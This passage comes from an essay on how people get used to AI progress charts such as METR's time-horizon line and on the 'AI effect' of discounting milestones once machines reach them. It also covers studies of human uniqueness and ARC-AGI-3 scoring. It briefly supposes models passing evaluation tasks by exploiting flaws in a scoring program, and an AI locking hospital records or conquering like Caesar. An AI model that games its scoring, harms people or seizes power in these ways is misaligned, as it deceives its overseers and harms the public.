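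The researchers then made the program assume much less scatter in the temperatures than they really had, and it became more inclined to find sudden shifts in them too. So the program treated gradual change as noise because it had allowed for noise, which is reasonable with temperatures. Readers may do something similar, although the experiments do not show that they reason like the program. Emotion may also play a part, because a lake that no longer freezes means no more skating. When the researchers relabelled the lake record as years above or below 29°F, participants reacted less strongly if the trend was unclear, but about as strongly as before if it was clear.

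Liu and colleagues' experiments show that the form of a record affects how serious a change seems, even when the trend is equally strong, but they did not test habituation. Participants saw eighty years of data in one sitting, and the researchers recommend experiments in which the data arrive bit by bit. An average of 6.6 out of 10 also does not suggest indifference.

METR's line rises so steeply compared with its scatter that nobody could mistake the whole trend for noise. But METR's range for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, spanned about two doublings, so a reader who expects the old trend can attribute almost any new point to measurement error. The trend could speed up for several readings before she noticed. The nearest equivalent to the lake record is a list of milestones, each of which AI either has or has not reached. If Liu and colleagues' result carried over, milestones should make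 AI progress seem more dramatic than the line does, provided that people still think the milestones matter once a machine has reached them.

### How expectations follow a rising line

AI time horizons keep doubling, whereas the tone in laboratory experiments stays the same and the climate warms slowly. A small model with invented numbers illustrates why this difference matters. It follows an idea, which Gershman traces to the psychologist E. N. Sokolov, that the strength of a response depends on the gap between the stimulus and what the organism expected.

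Suppose that a reader has some level in mind before each new reading. When the reading differs from it, she moves her expectation by a fraction *a* of the surprise. If the series rises by *g* each time, then

next surprise = (1 − a) × last surprise + g

If the time horizon is measured in doublings, as on METR's logarithmic axis, and doubles once per reading, then g = 1. With a = 0.25, she corrects a quarter of her surprise after each reading. The first reading is one doubling above what she expected, so her surprise is 1. Her correction leaves 0.75, but the series rises by another doubling, so her surprise at the second reading is 1.75. At the third it is 2.31. It keeps growing towards g/a = 4, where her correction would be one doubling per reading and match the rise. A surprise of 4 means she expects a one-hour horizon when the real one is sixteen hours.

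So a reader who gets used only to the level of a rising series keeps being surprised. She would stop being surprised if the series jumped once and then stayed at its new level. This is what happens in ordinary laboratory experiments, and roughly what happened in the counties where the same unusual cold returned year after year.

She can predict the series better if she also learns its slope. Suppose she keeps an estimate of how much the series usually rises, adds it to her expectation each time, and corrects that estimate by a quarter of each surprise. The table shows her surprise, in doublings, for all three cases.

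| Reading | One jump, then no change | Steady rise, learns the level only | Steady rise, learns level and slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 2.31 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 2.73 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 3.05 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 3.29 | 0.00 |
| Long run | 0 | 4 | 0 |

After the sixth reading she expects slightly too much for a while, and then her surprise settles at zero. From then on, only a change in slope surprises her. If the horizon begins to double twice between readings instead of once, the next reading is a full doubling above what she expected. The change from a doubling every seven months to one every 3.6 months was about that large. A slowdown would surprise her just as much in the other direction.

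Her surprise also depends on whether she thinks in hours or in doublings. Suppose she thinks in hours, and the horizon goes from 1 hour to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. If she learns only the level, her surprise grows towards 80% of each new value. Even if she learns the latest rise perfectly and adds it on, she expects 12 hours after seeing 4 and 8, but the horizon reaches 16. She then expects 24, and it reaches 32. Her estimate is always short by a quarter of the new value, so the shortfall in hours doubles every time. To avoid this, she has to expect a doubling, which people find hard to do unaided because of exponential growth bias.

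METR's axis makes the trend easy to predict, however, because anyone can extend a straight line with a ruler. People who often look at the chart may therefore stop being surprised, while those who only hear the latest horizon in hours could be surprised each time. Gershman's model assumes that organisms register the strength of a stimulus on a logarithmic scale, as people roughly do with loudness. If people also thought of working time this way, every doubling would feel like an equal step. But reading that a model can do sixteen hours of work is very different from hearing a noise, so people might not judge the numbers on that scale.

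The model also shows a problem with applying the Twitter result directly to AI. Suppose that people's idea of normal weather lags four years behind and that a place warms by 0.3°C per decade. Their idea of normal would be off by about 0.1°C, which nobody would notice among ordinary swings of several degrees. If people's idea of normal AI also lagged by four years, and horizons doubled every seven months, each new model would have a horizon more than a hundred times longer than they thought of as normal. People who got used to AI only as fast as they get used to weather would be constantly surprised. For the claim about charts to hold, people's baseline has to move much faster, or they have to learn to expect the rate of improvement. Regular readers of METR's chart could plausibly do either, but nobody seems to have measured how fast their baseline moves.

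### From weather to AI charts

Everyone feels the weather, but a chart affects only the people who look at it, and most people have probably never seen METR's. They may have become used to AI through products and headlines, but not to the chart. The claim therefore applies most directly to the fairly small group who follow such charts, including researchers, investors, journalists and some officials. They have outsized influence because they decide what the public hears and which warnings reach governments. They are also unusual people to study, since many had views about AI before they saw any chart.

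Cold also continued to lower people's mood after they had stopped remarking on it, and that discomfort might still remind them that they had a problem. A new point on METR's chart causes no discomfort, so once a reader has lost interest in the trend, nothing in the chart will force her to think about it again. She could lose interest more completely than people do with the weather.

Noticing the trend on METR's chart takes less memory than noticing a change in the weather. People have to remember what winters used to be like, and they seem to forget within a decade. The chart shows the early models next to the latest one every time it appears, so someone whose baseline has moved up to the latest model can still see where the line began if she looks.

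There appears to be no published experiment in which the same people saw successive readings of an AI progress chart and reported their concern after each one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience of a single event at Harvard University, notes that there has been comparatively little research on how audiences update their beliefs about AI risk.

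The closest experiment tested only one exposure. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that Menon and Zhang told some participants that major advances in AI were close and others that they were distant. The first group was not significantly more alarmed. According to ScienceBlog, the researchers acknowledge that a single survey can't track changes in people's views over months or years of AI news. Their result still complicates the case for habituation, because repetition can only weaken a response that people had to begin with. If people barely react the first time they hear that powerful AI may be near, habituation may not explain their indifference to later reports.

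## The AI effect: how milestones are discounted once machines reach them

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that milestones could make AI progress more striking than a smooth line does, as long as people still think the milestones matter. Computer scientists have complained for more than fifty years that people stop thinking a milestone matters once a machine reaches it.

### How the idea took shape

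Alan Turing anticipated something like the AI effect before any computer could play chess. In a 1948 report quoted in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), he wrote that people have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a machine whose behaviour they can explain and predict. He also noticed the opposite tendency, writing that playing chess against a machine feels like a contest with something alive. Psychologists now call that tendency the ELIZA effect, after a simple 1960s chatbot that some users treated as if it understood them.

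The best known statement of the AI effect is Tesler's theorem, which the computer scientist Larry Tesler formulated around 1970. Most people know Douglas Hofstadter's version, from his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*: AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Tesler writes in his *CV* that he actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

The two versions lead to different predictions. Suppose a bank buys software that detects forged signatures. On Hofstadter's version, the bank will soon stop calling the software AI. On Tesler's version, people will decide that detecting forgeries never took intelligence, even when a clerk did it. Tesler's reason was that many people define humanity partly by its unique intelligence, so anything a machine or an animal can do has to be something else.

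Pamela McCorduck described two patterns in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI. In a passage that Daring Fireball (2016) reproduces, she wrote that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple problem, critics answered, "That's not thinking". In what she called an "odd paradox", other fields take over the AI systems that work, and AI researchers are left with the problems they have not solved.

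In 2002 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who ran MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said that each piece of AI stops being magical when researchers figure it out, and that the usual response is "Oh, that's just a computation" (quoted in Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson, *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Brooks said "we", so he was describing people in the field as well as outside critics. He added that people in the field used to joke that AI stood for "almost implemented".

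Other writers have seen movement in the opposite direction. Turing predicted in 1950 that within about fifty years the public would have no qualms about saying that computers think, as The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* recounts. In 1955 four founders of AI defined their problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. By that standard a task still counts after a machine has learned it, and *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) likewise treats each newly automated task as one more that falls under Turing's definition of thinking. Even McCorduck, in a short piece for the website Edge, wrote that whether machines can think was a burning question for three decades until the answer was "Of course". These are impressions from well-placed observers, who did not count how many people changed their minds or in which direction.

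### Redefinition, absorption and human uniqueness

People who redefine an ability conclude that it never needed intelligence. Turing and Brooks both thought people do this because they understand how the machine works. If they were right, people should find it harder to do with today's language models, because even the developers cannot fully explain how a model arrives at a particular answer. People do dismiss these models as pattern matchers, but that describes how the models learned more than how they solve a given problem.

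Some people don't need to redefine intelligence when a machine reaches a milestone, because they decided beforehand that no achievement by a computer could count. Minsky (1982), in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, observed that most people believe computers will never really think and regard any apparent exception as a "superficial imitation" of human intelligence. Someone who believes this doesn't lower her opinion of chess when a computer wins at it.

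Technology tends to lose the AI label once it is absorbed into everyday use. Bolter (1984) remarked in *Artificial Intelligence* that commercial robots, whose designers drew on twenty years of AI research, had become too practical to interest many AI specialists. The best figures come from a November 2023 poll of 1,527 American adults by Gustafson and his co-authors. Only 31% considered navigation apps to be AI, compared with 38% for translation tools, 39% for spelling and grammar checkers, 60% for virtual assistants and 61% for chatbots.

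The pollsters interpret these results as an example of Tesler's theorem, but a single poll cannot show that people have stopped calling a technology AI. Perhaps only 31% would have called navigation apps AI when the apps were new. Just 58% counted humanoid robots that hold conversations as AI, and hardly anyone owns one, so familiarity cannot explain that low figure. Companies have since begun advertising ordinary software as AI, which may have reversed the pattern. Even if people do stop seeing familiar products as AI, this should matter little for a capability trend chart, which plots only the newest models.

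People may also discount machines to protect a sense that humans are special. McCorduck thought the real quarrel was over the social definition of thinking, among intellectuals who based their identity mainly on their intelligence. This motive would apply however a machine works. It would be stronger for a chess program that played by deep and mysterious insight than for one that searched through millions of positions, because the first would threaten human uniqueness more. Psychologists have tested this mechanism more directly than the other two.

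### Santoro and Monin's experiments

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists then at Stanford University, started from social identity theory, according to which people define their own group by contrast with other groups. They wondered whether AI had become one of those other groups. If so, people who hear about its progress should change their idea of what makes someone human.

*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes the method most fully. The researchers listed 20 human attributes, ten they thought people share with AI and ten they thought were distinctively human.

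| Shared with AI | Distinctive to humans |
|---|---|
| Doing computations | Having culture |
| Using language | Holding beliefs |
| Implementing rules | Having a sense of humor |
| Forecasting the future | Being moral |
| Using logic | Being spiritual |
| Communicating | Having desires |
| Recognizing faces | Feeling happy |
| Remembering things | Feeling love |
| Sensing temperatures | Having a personality |
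| Detecting sounds | Having relationships |

To check the division into shared and distinctive attributes, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each one. Respondents rated humans higher on all 20, by a little on the shared attributes and by a lot on the distinctive ones.

The main experiment split about 800 people into two groups. One read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution", and the other read about the remarkable features of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. The AI group gave higher ratings than the tree group to the distinctive attributes, such as personality, morality and relationships.

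One further experiment tested whether the article worked only because it led people to think of a non-human thing in human terms, and another tested whether participants had guessed what the researchers wanted and obliged them. In the last experiment, the researchers only mentioned that AI was advancing, and the result was the same. Santoro and Monin report almost 5,000 participants across all the experiments.

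Neither Simmons's article nor the researchers' own summary gives the size of the effect. The experiments repeatedly found it, which is good evidence that it exists, but a sample that large can reveal quite a small shift, so the effect may still be small.

Santoro and Monin had expected people to downgrade the shared attributes, as Tesler's theorem would lead one to expect, but readers of the AI article still rated logic and language as just as essential to being human. Santoro and Monin named their finding the AI effect, yet it differs from the one that Tesler and McCorduck described, because participants rated love and humour as more essential than they otherwise would have, instead of dismissing logic as nothing special. This supports the idea that people defend human uniqueness, but not the idea that they redefine an ability once a machine has it. It does not refute redefinition either,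 since the researchers did not ask participants whether a machine that uses logic is intelligent.

AI can also make people seem less human. *AI-induced dehumanization* found that people who meet an AI agent with social and emotional skills attribute something like a human mind to it. They then see real people, particularly employees, as closer to machines and treat them worse. The effect weakened when the agent had abilities that no human has, and people then contrasted the two. Both results could be right, because Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to humans in general, whereas this research looked at how human particular people seem. But if chatbots seem warm and funny, people may find it harder to regard the attributes in the right-hand column as distinctively human.

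Santoro and Monin collected their data in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. Monin told Simmons that the effect had probably grown since, with so much news about AI. He and Santoro raise the opposite possibility in their summary, that people will get used to AI advances and no longer feel the need to rethink what makes them human. Their experiments can't show which is right, because each participant read about AI once and gave ratings right afterwards.

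### Judging art and writing after AI

The preprint *Moving the Goal Posts* examines whether AI also changes how people judge human work. It compares discussions in Reddit art forums and critics' reviews on Artnet from before ChatGPT's release with those from after it. After the release, writers gave more importance to criteria that could not apply to AI. This comparison is suggestive at best, because ChatGPT produced text and image generators had reached the public a few months earlier. A preregistered experiment provides stronger evidence. Some participants evaluated an AI-made sculpture and then a human-made one, while others saw only human-made sculptures. When judging the human-made sculpture, those who had seen the AI-made one first gave more weight to criteria that apply less to AI.

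So the shift that Santoro and Monin found in abstract ratings also appears when people judge an actual object. It is still a shift in what people value, which is quite different from what they fear.

In other experiments, researchers keep the work the same and change only what people believe about its author. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a series of such experiments and reports that the bias against AI writing was very hard to shift. In one of them, according to the study's *Online Appendix*, 1,440 people chosen to be representative of the American population by age, race and gender rated poems that ChatGPT had written. The researchers examined whether disclosing this mattered more for poems in the first person, which might seem to need a human behind them, than for poems in the third. Because the poem is the same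 in designs like this, a lower rating means that people are marking down the author, not that they have discovered the task was easy.

The bias may also be comforting. Dolan (2025), in *Artificial confidence*, reports that people felt more creative after seeing jokes, poems, pictures or stories they believed an AI had made than after seeing work they attributed to a person. Someone who feels better about her own poems after reading a machine's is unlikely to find the machine's poem alarming, although the study was about confidence, not concern about AI.

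How far this carries over to ordinary life is uncertain. PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive color and brightness* quotes de Rooij, whose meta-analysis covered the bias in visual art. He found the bias particularly strong in online studies and warned that some of them may provoke negative reactions with no clear counterpart in the real world.

### Four milestones, before and after

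In a clear case of the AI effect, a person says that a task requires intelligence, then denies it after a machine performs the task. Such cases are harder to find than the literature implies. Suppose half of all commentators think chess requires intelligence and half do not. The first group will attract attention while machines are losing, and the second will attract it once a machine wins. Readers will think that opinion has shifted, even though no commentator has changed their mind.

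In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might announce that it was bored and would prefer to discuss poetry. In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, though Kasparov won the match. Soon afterwards, the computer scientist Ernest Davis judged in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that events had thoroughly disproved the prediction, because Deep Blue played superbly but could not answer the question "What is checkmate?".

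But if Davis remembered correctly, he had not changed his standards, because he had thought Hofstadter's prediction far-fetched when he first read it. He also discounted the next milestone in advance. Davis argued that Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and finding the machine's weaknesses, and that this ability to abstract would remain far more valuable even if a later program overcame it at chess. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, anyone who had accepted Davis's argument already had a reason not to be impressed.

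The computer's victory impressed many people and, as Invention & Technology noted, brought new attention to AI and to whether computers can think. A critic in The American Scholar accepted that computers keep performing feats that look like thought, but still insisted that they are not thinking. Two decades after the match, *In folly ripe. In reason rotten. Putting machine theology to rest* (2017) still called intelligence and a machine's winning "incongruent".

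In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Go has far too many positions for the kind of search that had won at chess, and many specialists had expected such a win to take years longer. AlphaGo had learned to play largely from human games and from games against itself, so critics could no longer say that the machine had just out-calculated its opponent. Santoro told Simmons that people discussing such milestones often seemed defensive and turned the conversation to what AI could not yet do. Monin recalled the refrain that it was "just mimicry and pattern matching". People were still discounting the machines, but for a different reason, which could mean that they were protecting a conclusion or that chess and Go programs had different shortcomings. Santoro and Monin were describing conversations they had noticed, which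 gave them the idea for their experiments.

The Turing test had the highest reputation of the four beforehand. John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, two of the field's founders, called it a "strong criterion" in 1956. In the novel *2001: A Space Odyssey*, a computer passes it easily, and the narrator explains that such a machine is thinking by any sensible definition of the word. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a human and a program at once and then decide which was which. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it over the real person as the human 73% of the time.

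By then the test had already lost much of its standing. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), which treats the matter as settled a year before Jones and Bergen's result, recalls that Marvin Minsky called the test "a joke, sort of" in a 2013 interview. He also said that Turing had meant it as one way to evaluate a machine, never as the way to decide whether a machine was really intelligent. Minsky was one of the four founders who defined the AI problem in 1955 in terms close to Turing's, so he comes closer than Davis to being an example of one person who set a standard and later dismissed it. But he dismissed the test twelve years before Jones and Bergen's study, so their result cannot have prompted him.

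FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. In September 2026, Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. Epoch had corrected the problems in between, so the two results come from slightly different sets, but the gap is far too large for the corrections to explain.

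It is too early to say whether mathematicians will decide that these problems needed less insight than they had supposed. The general public may have nothing to discount, because few people had heard of FrontierMath and no novel had presented solving it as a sign that a machine could think. Researchers replace a saturated test with a harder one because a test that every model passes measures nothing, but this still looks like moving the goalposts. Someone who follows AI through news of the latest tests will therefore keep seeing low scores, such as the best models' initial scores of below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, and could get the impression that machines are always near the bottom of the scale.

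### Denying intelligence without losing the fear

The AI effect makes milestones less alarming only if people who deny that a machine is intelligent also fear it less. The experiments and the poll do not test this. Santoro and Monin asked people what is essential to being human, the art experiments measured views on what makes a good sculpture or poem, and the poll measured which products people think are AI.

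We can easily judge what a program does without deciding whether it is intelligent. If a program breaks into a hospital's computers and locks the patient records, the surgeons have the same problem whether or not they would call the program intelligent. A passage in Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Douglas Hofstadter* describes an extreme case, in which a future AI does the kind of thing that Alexander the Great and Caesar did. Thousands of years later, alien archaeologists examine what is left and conclude that the AI only matched patterns in its training data and never showed true intelligence. The passage adds that for decades AI has kept surprising people with how much it can do without being generally intelligent.

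People do seem able to see very little mind in a machine and still think of it as something that does harm. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports how 975 participants rated 26 entities, some of them AI systems. Participants rated the AIs' capacity to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and ants. They thought ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. Yet they held a Tesla Full Self-Driving car about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, although holding something responsible is not the same as fearing it.

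In *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025) asked the same 470 Americans about AI's mind and about the threat AI poses to human identity and to people's material interests (a "realistic" threat). However, they varied whether participants believed that an AI or a human had made the art. Testing whether discounting reduces fear would require varying whether people had a reason to discount an achievement, for instance by explaining to half of them how the machine did it.

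Whether people who deny that a machine is intelligent also fear it less probably depends on what they are afraid of. Suppose a woman worries about generally intelligent machines and thinks, as Hofstadter did in 1979, that a machine would need general intelligence to become chess champion. Deep Blue's victory should alarm her, but her worry should fall back once she learns how little else it can do. Her brother, a translator, worries about losing his job. He can agree that translation software understands nothing and be no less worried, because his clients pay only for the translations.

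Santoro and Monin theorise that people emphasise love and humour because AI has threatened their sense of being special. If so, a person who insists that a machine isn't really intelligent may be disturbed by it, and a pollster could misread her remark as indifference. Making the remark may or may not relieve the feeling, though the experiments on creative confidence are weak evidence that it does.

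### A curve or a list of milestones

A smooth curve of AI progress becomes predictable, whereas milestones divide the same progress into events that newspapers can report and people can remember. But a milestone needs a description, such as "beats the world champion at chess", and once a machine has done it, people can decide that the achievement means less than the description suggested.

After Deep Blue's victory, the attention came first and much of the discounting followed, so a milestone can raise concern for a while even if people later discount most of its importance. Suppose someone's concern about AI is 3 out of 10. Each milestone raises it by 2 points, and over the next month it falls by 1.5 as she discounts the milestone. A month after each one, she would say it was less important than it had seemed, but after six her concern would be 6. If it fell by the full 2 points each time,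 it would still be 3. Nobody has measured how much of the initial reaction lasts, and people who discount a milestone in advance, as Davis did, may react little to begin with.

The milestones that writers add to METR's line may be harder to discount than chess or the Turing test. Philosophers and computer scientists had proposed those two as marks of thought, so critics could reply that they were not. Nobody claimed that doing a week's work was the essence of intelligence, so someone who wants to dismiss the report that GPT-6 Astra can finish week-long tasks gains little by saying that it does not really think. They have to argue that the tasks are unlike real work or that the model would fail outside the test, and measurements could disprove either claim.

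## The case that discounting a milestone is often correct

Before 1997, everyone who could play chess at championship level could also follow an argument, plan a journey and learn a new card game, so chess seemed a fair test of general reasoning. Deep Blue then beat the world champion without being able to do any of those other things. People who thought less of chess as a test afterwards had learned that playing it well doesn't require general reasoning. On this view, much of what looks like the AI effect is people correcting a mistaken belief about what a task requires.

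### Skill and intelligence

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, makes this argument at length in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He reasons that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things too. It is therefore reasonable to think that a strong human player is intelligent. A machine may have reached the same level in another way, in which case its skill at chess is little evidence of what else it could learn.

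He therefore rejects McCorduck's complaint about critics who say "that's not thinking". He thinks the complaint confuses a process with its product. The engineers used intelligence to build Deep Blue, but the finished program is no more intelligent than the paper on which a mathematician has written a proof.

Researchers had once expected to learn more from chess because they assumed a program would need the same abilities as a human player. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed those abilities, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Chollet argues that people can apply general abilities to chess, but a programmer who only wants to win at chess can take shortcuts that don't require those abilities.

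A person can be right to be impressed by a milestone at first and unimpressed later. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain computer is generally intelligent. She thinks a generally intelligent machine would have a 90% chance of beating the world chess champion, and any other machine only 5%. When she hears that the computer has won, she should raise her estimate to 67% (0.09 out of 0.135). Then she learns that fast search is enough to win at chess, so a machine without general intelligence would have had an 80% chance. Her estimate should now fall to 11%, almost where it started. She still means the same thing by general intelligence, but now thinks a chess win is weaker evidence of it.

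According to Chollet, developers can give a program skill without general ability by building in their own knowledge of the task, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by giving it enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. The program could also play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can pick up a new one on the first try.

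Chollet concludes that skill at a task known in advance never demonstrates intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. To measure this, he published a set of 1,000 puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, later called ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver sees about three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet kept 200 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

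### What happened on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs Chollet's tests, released the third version in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best AI score at launch, 0.37%.

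That number does not mean that Gemini solved 0.37% of the games. For each level that an AI completes, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that takes 100 actions where this player took 10 scores 1%, and if it gets down to 20 actions it scores 25%. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester scored only 48%. The formula therefore makes an inefficient player look almost incapable, and allows scores to shoot up once a model becomes a few times more efficient.

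The set-up also lowered the scores. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined a poor result for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's best model at the time. The official harness, the software that connects a model to the test, discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the record grew long, dropped the oldest moves too. Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. When OpenAI's staff let it keep its reasoning and summarise long records, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but it is strange to test a model's learning while deleting its plans.

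On 3 September ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with a harness that kept its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize explains that the standard harness is for comparing models on equal terms, while the other measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

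Many reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did the same. The fair way to measure how much Astra improved on Sol is to compare 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise. But someone who worries about what people can do with Astra has reason to look at the 99.9%, because any developer can switch on the features behind it.

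OpenAI said in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates" the test. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, similarly told Information Age that the test covers "a very specific part of AGI" and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

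Chollet's argument implies that a high score can come from preparation, and ARC-AGI-3 has produced a clear example. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had written for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Astra's score of 99.9% is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI says the settings it used do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and the score came from games that are not public.

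### Criticism of METR's chart

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, also gives reasons not to be alarmed by METR's chart. His *Misplaced panic over AI progress* responds to the reading of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. He objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar when unreliability is the technology's main problem. He says the graph has plenty of room left if one demands 80% or 95% success, in reply to people who said Mythos had "broken" it because METR was running out of hard enough tasks. He also points out that the tasks are about software, where a program can check the answer, and that early doubling proves little about the future, since babies also double in weight but don't keep doubling.

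METR accepts much of this. In a note on the chart's limits, one of METR's lead researchers writes that some work is worth handing to AI only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that METR cannot measure a 99% time horizon with its present tasks. That would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. Time horizons also vary with the kind of work. In a follow-up study, horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but those for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

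The shortage of long tasks also makes METR's results sensitive to how it treats cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks and passes six, two of them by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. The model's success rate is 60% if METR counts those two runs as successes, 40% if it counts them as failures, and 50% if it leaves them out. A decision about two runs can therefore put the model's 50% horizon above or below eight hours.

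In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the newsletter Transformer, Nathan Witkin goes further and says that the chart supports no meaningful conclusions. He mainly criticizes the human timings. METR had about three for each task, mostly from people it had found through its employees' professional contacts. It paid them by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task, so most people would have made more money by working slowly. On some problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than these outsiders. Witkin also checked 35 groups of tasks from METR's main collection and found that 21 had public tasks or solutions, which models may have seen in training.

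How much this matters depends on whether the error is the same for all tasks. If every human timing were five times too long, every horizon would also be five times too long, and the line would have the same slope. At one doubling every 3.6 months, AI would be about eight months behind where the chart puts it, or fifteen months behind if the timings were 18 times too long. A delay of that length would hardly reassure someone who finds the chart alarming.

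Witkin replies that the error is probably larger for long tasks, where expertise saves more time. An error that grows with task length would affect the slope. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the measured horizon doubled about 7.7 times in 35 months, or once every 4.5 months. If METR's time estimates were right for tasks of a few minutes but five times too long for tasks of several hours, the horizon would have doubled 5.4 times, or once every 6.5 months. The growth would be slower but still exponential. METR concedes part of this in its note, writing that a consistent error in its time estimates for the longer tasks could distort the measured speedup in 2025.

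Other choices affect the line too. METR enlarged its suite in January 2026 without strict selection criteria, and it thinks the new tasks probably reflect a slightly different trend. A reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four growth curves, one of which levels off, fit the data equally well. It also estimated that METR's horizons at 80% success are about ten times too long, because they describe a task of typical difficulty and don't account for how much difficulty varies.

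These are good reasons to ignore a headline that AI can now do two days' work, and to doubt any forecast that extends the line many years ahead. They are weaker reasons to ignore the rise so far. A commenter on Witkin's essay says the chart clearly contains some signal, and suggests that critics write down exactly where they expect the trend to fail.

### When discounting looks like bias

Chollet's argument gives people a respectable reason to dismiss any result they dislike, because every test is narrower than general intelligence and so leaves something out. If people were only correcting honest mistakes, they should sometimes find that a test understated what machines can do, as OpenAI did with ARC-AGI-3. Someone who finds a flaw in every high score but never in a low one is probably defending a conclusion they had already reached.

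The timing of an objection also matters, because anyone can name a missing ingredient after seeing what a machine has done. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) find that chatbots can satisfy traditional notions of intelligence, but still lack a body and, apparently, awareness. This may well be right, and they are candid about what chatbots can do. But a reader can't tell from such a list whether Pothos and Widdows would have accepted a chatbot as intelligent if they had written their criteria thirty years earlier.

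*Summits and Goalposts*, an essay written before Astra's result, borrows a test from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who asked whether a change to a theory predicts anything new. When the orbit of Uranus did not fit Newton's theory, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated its position, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the Earth at the centre of the universe, also adjusted their theory to fit awkward observations, but their adjustments predicted nothing new. By analogy, a critic of an AI milestone has learned something if the objection leads to a new test that a machine could pass or fail, but has moved the goalposts if the objection only protects the claim that machines are not intelligent.

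This suggests checking whether the critic said before the result what a pass would show, and whether the objection implies a prediction that could turn out wrong. Marcus made such a prediction in May, when he guessed that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of online jobs that AI can complete. Critics should also examine low scores as closely as high ones, and they must judge both by the same standard. Anyone who cited a score of 0.37% in March as evidence that AI cannot learn must treat 62.7% in September as evidence that it can.

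ARC Prize does fairly well on these checks. Chollet wrote in 2019, long before any program had mastered his puzzles, that their fixed format was a weakness and that an interactive test would be better. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's January report, listed exploration, planning and memory among the new games' requirements. The foundation therefore did not invent the idea of an interactive test to escape an embarrassing result.

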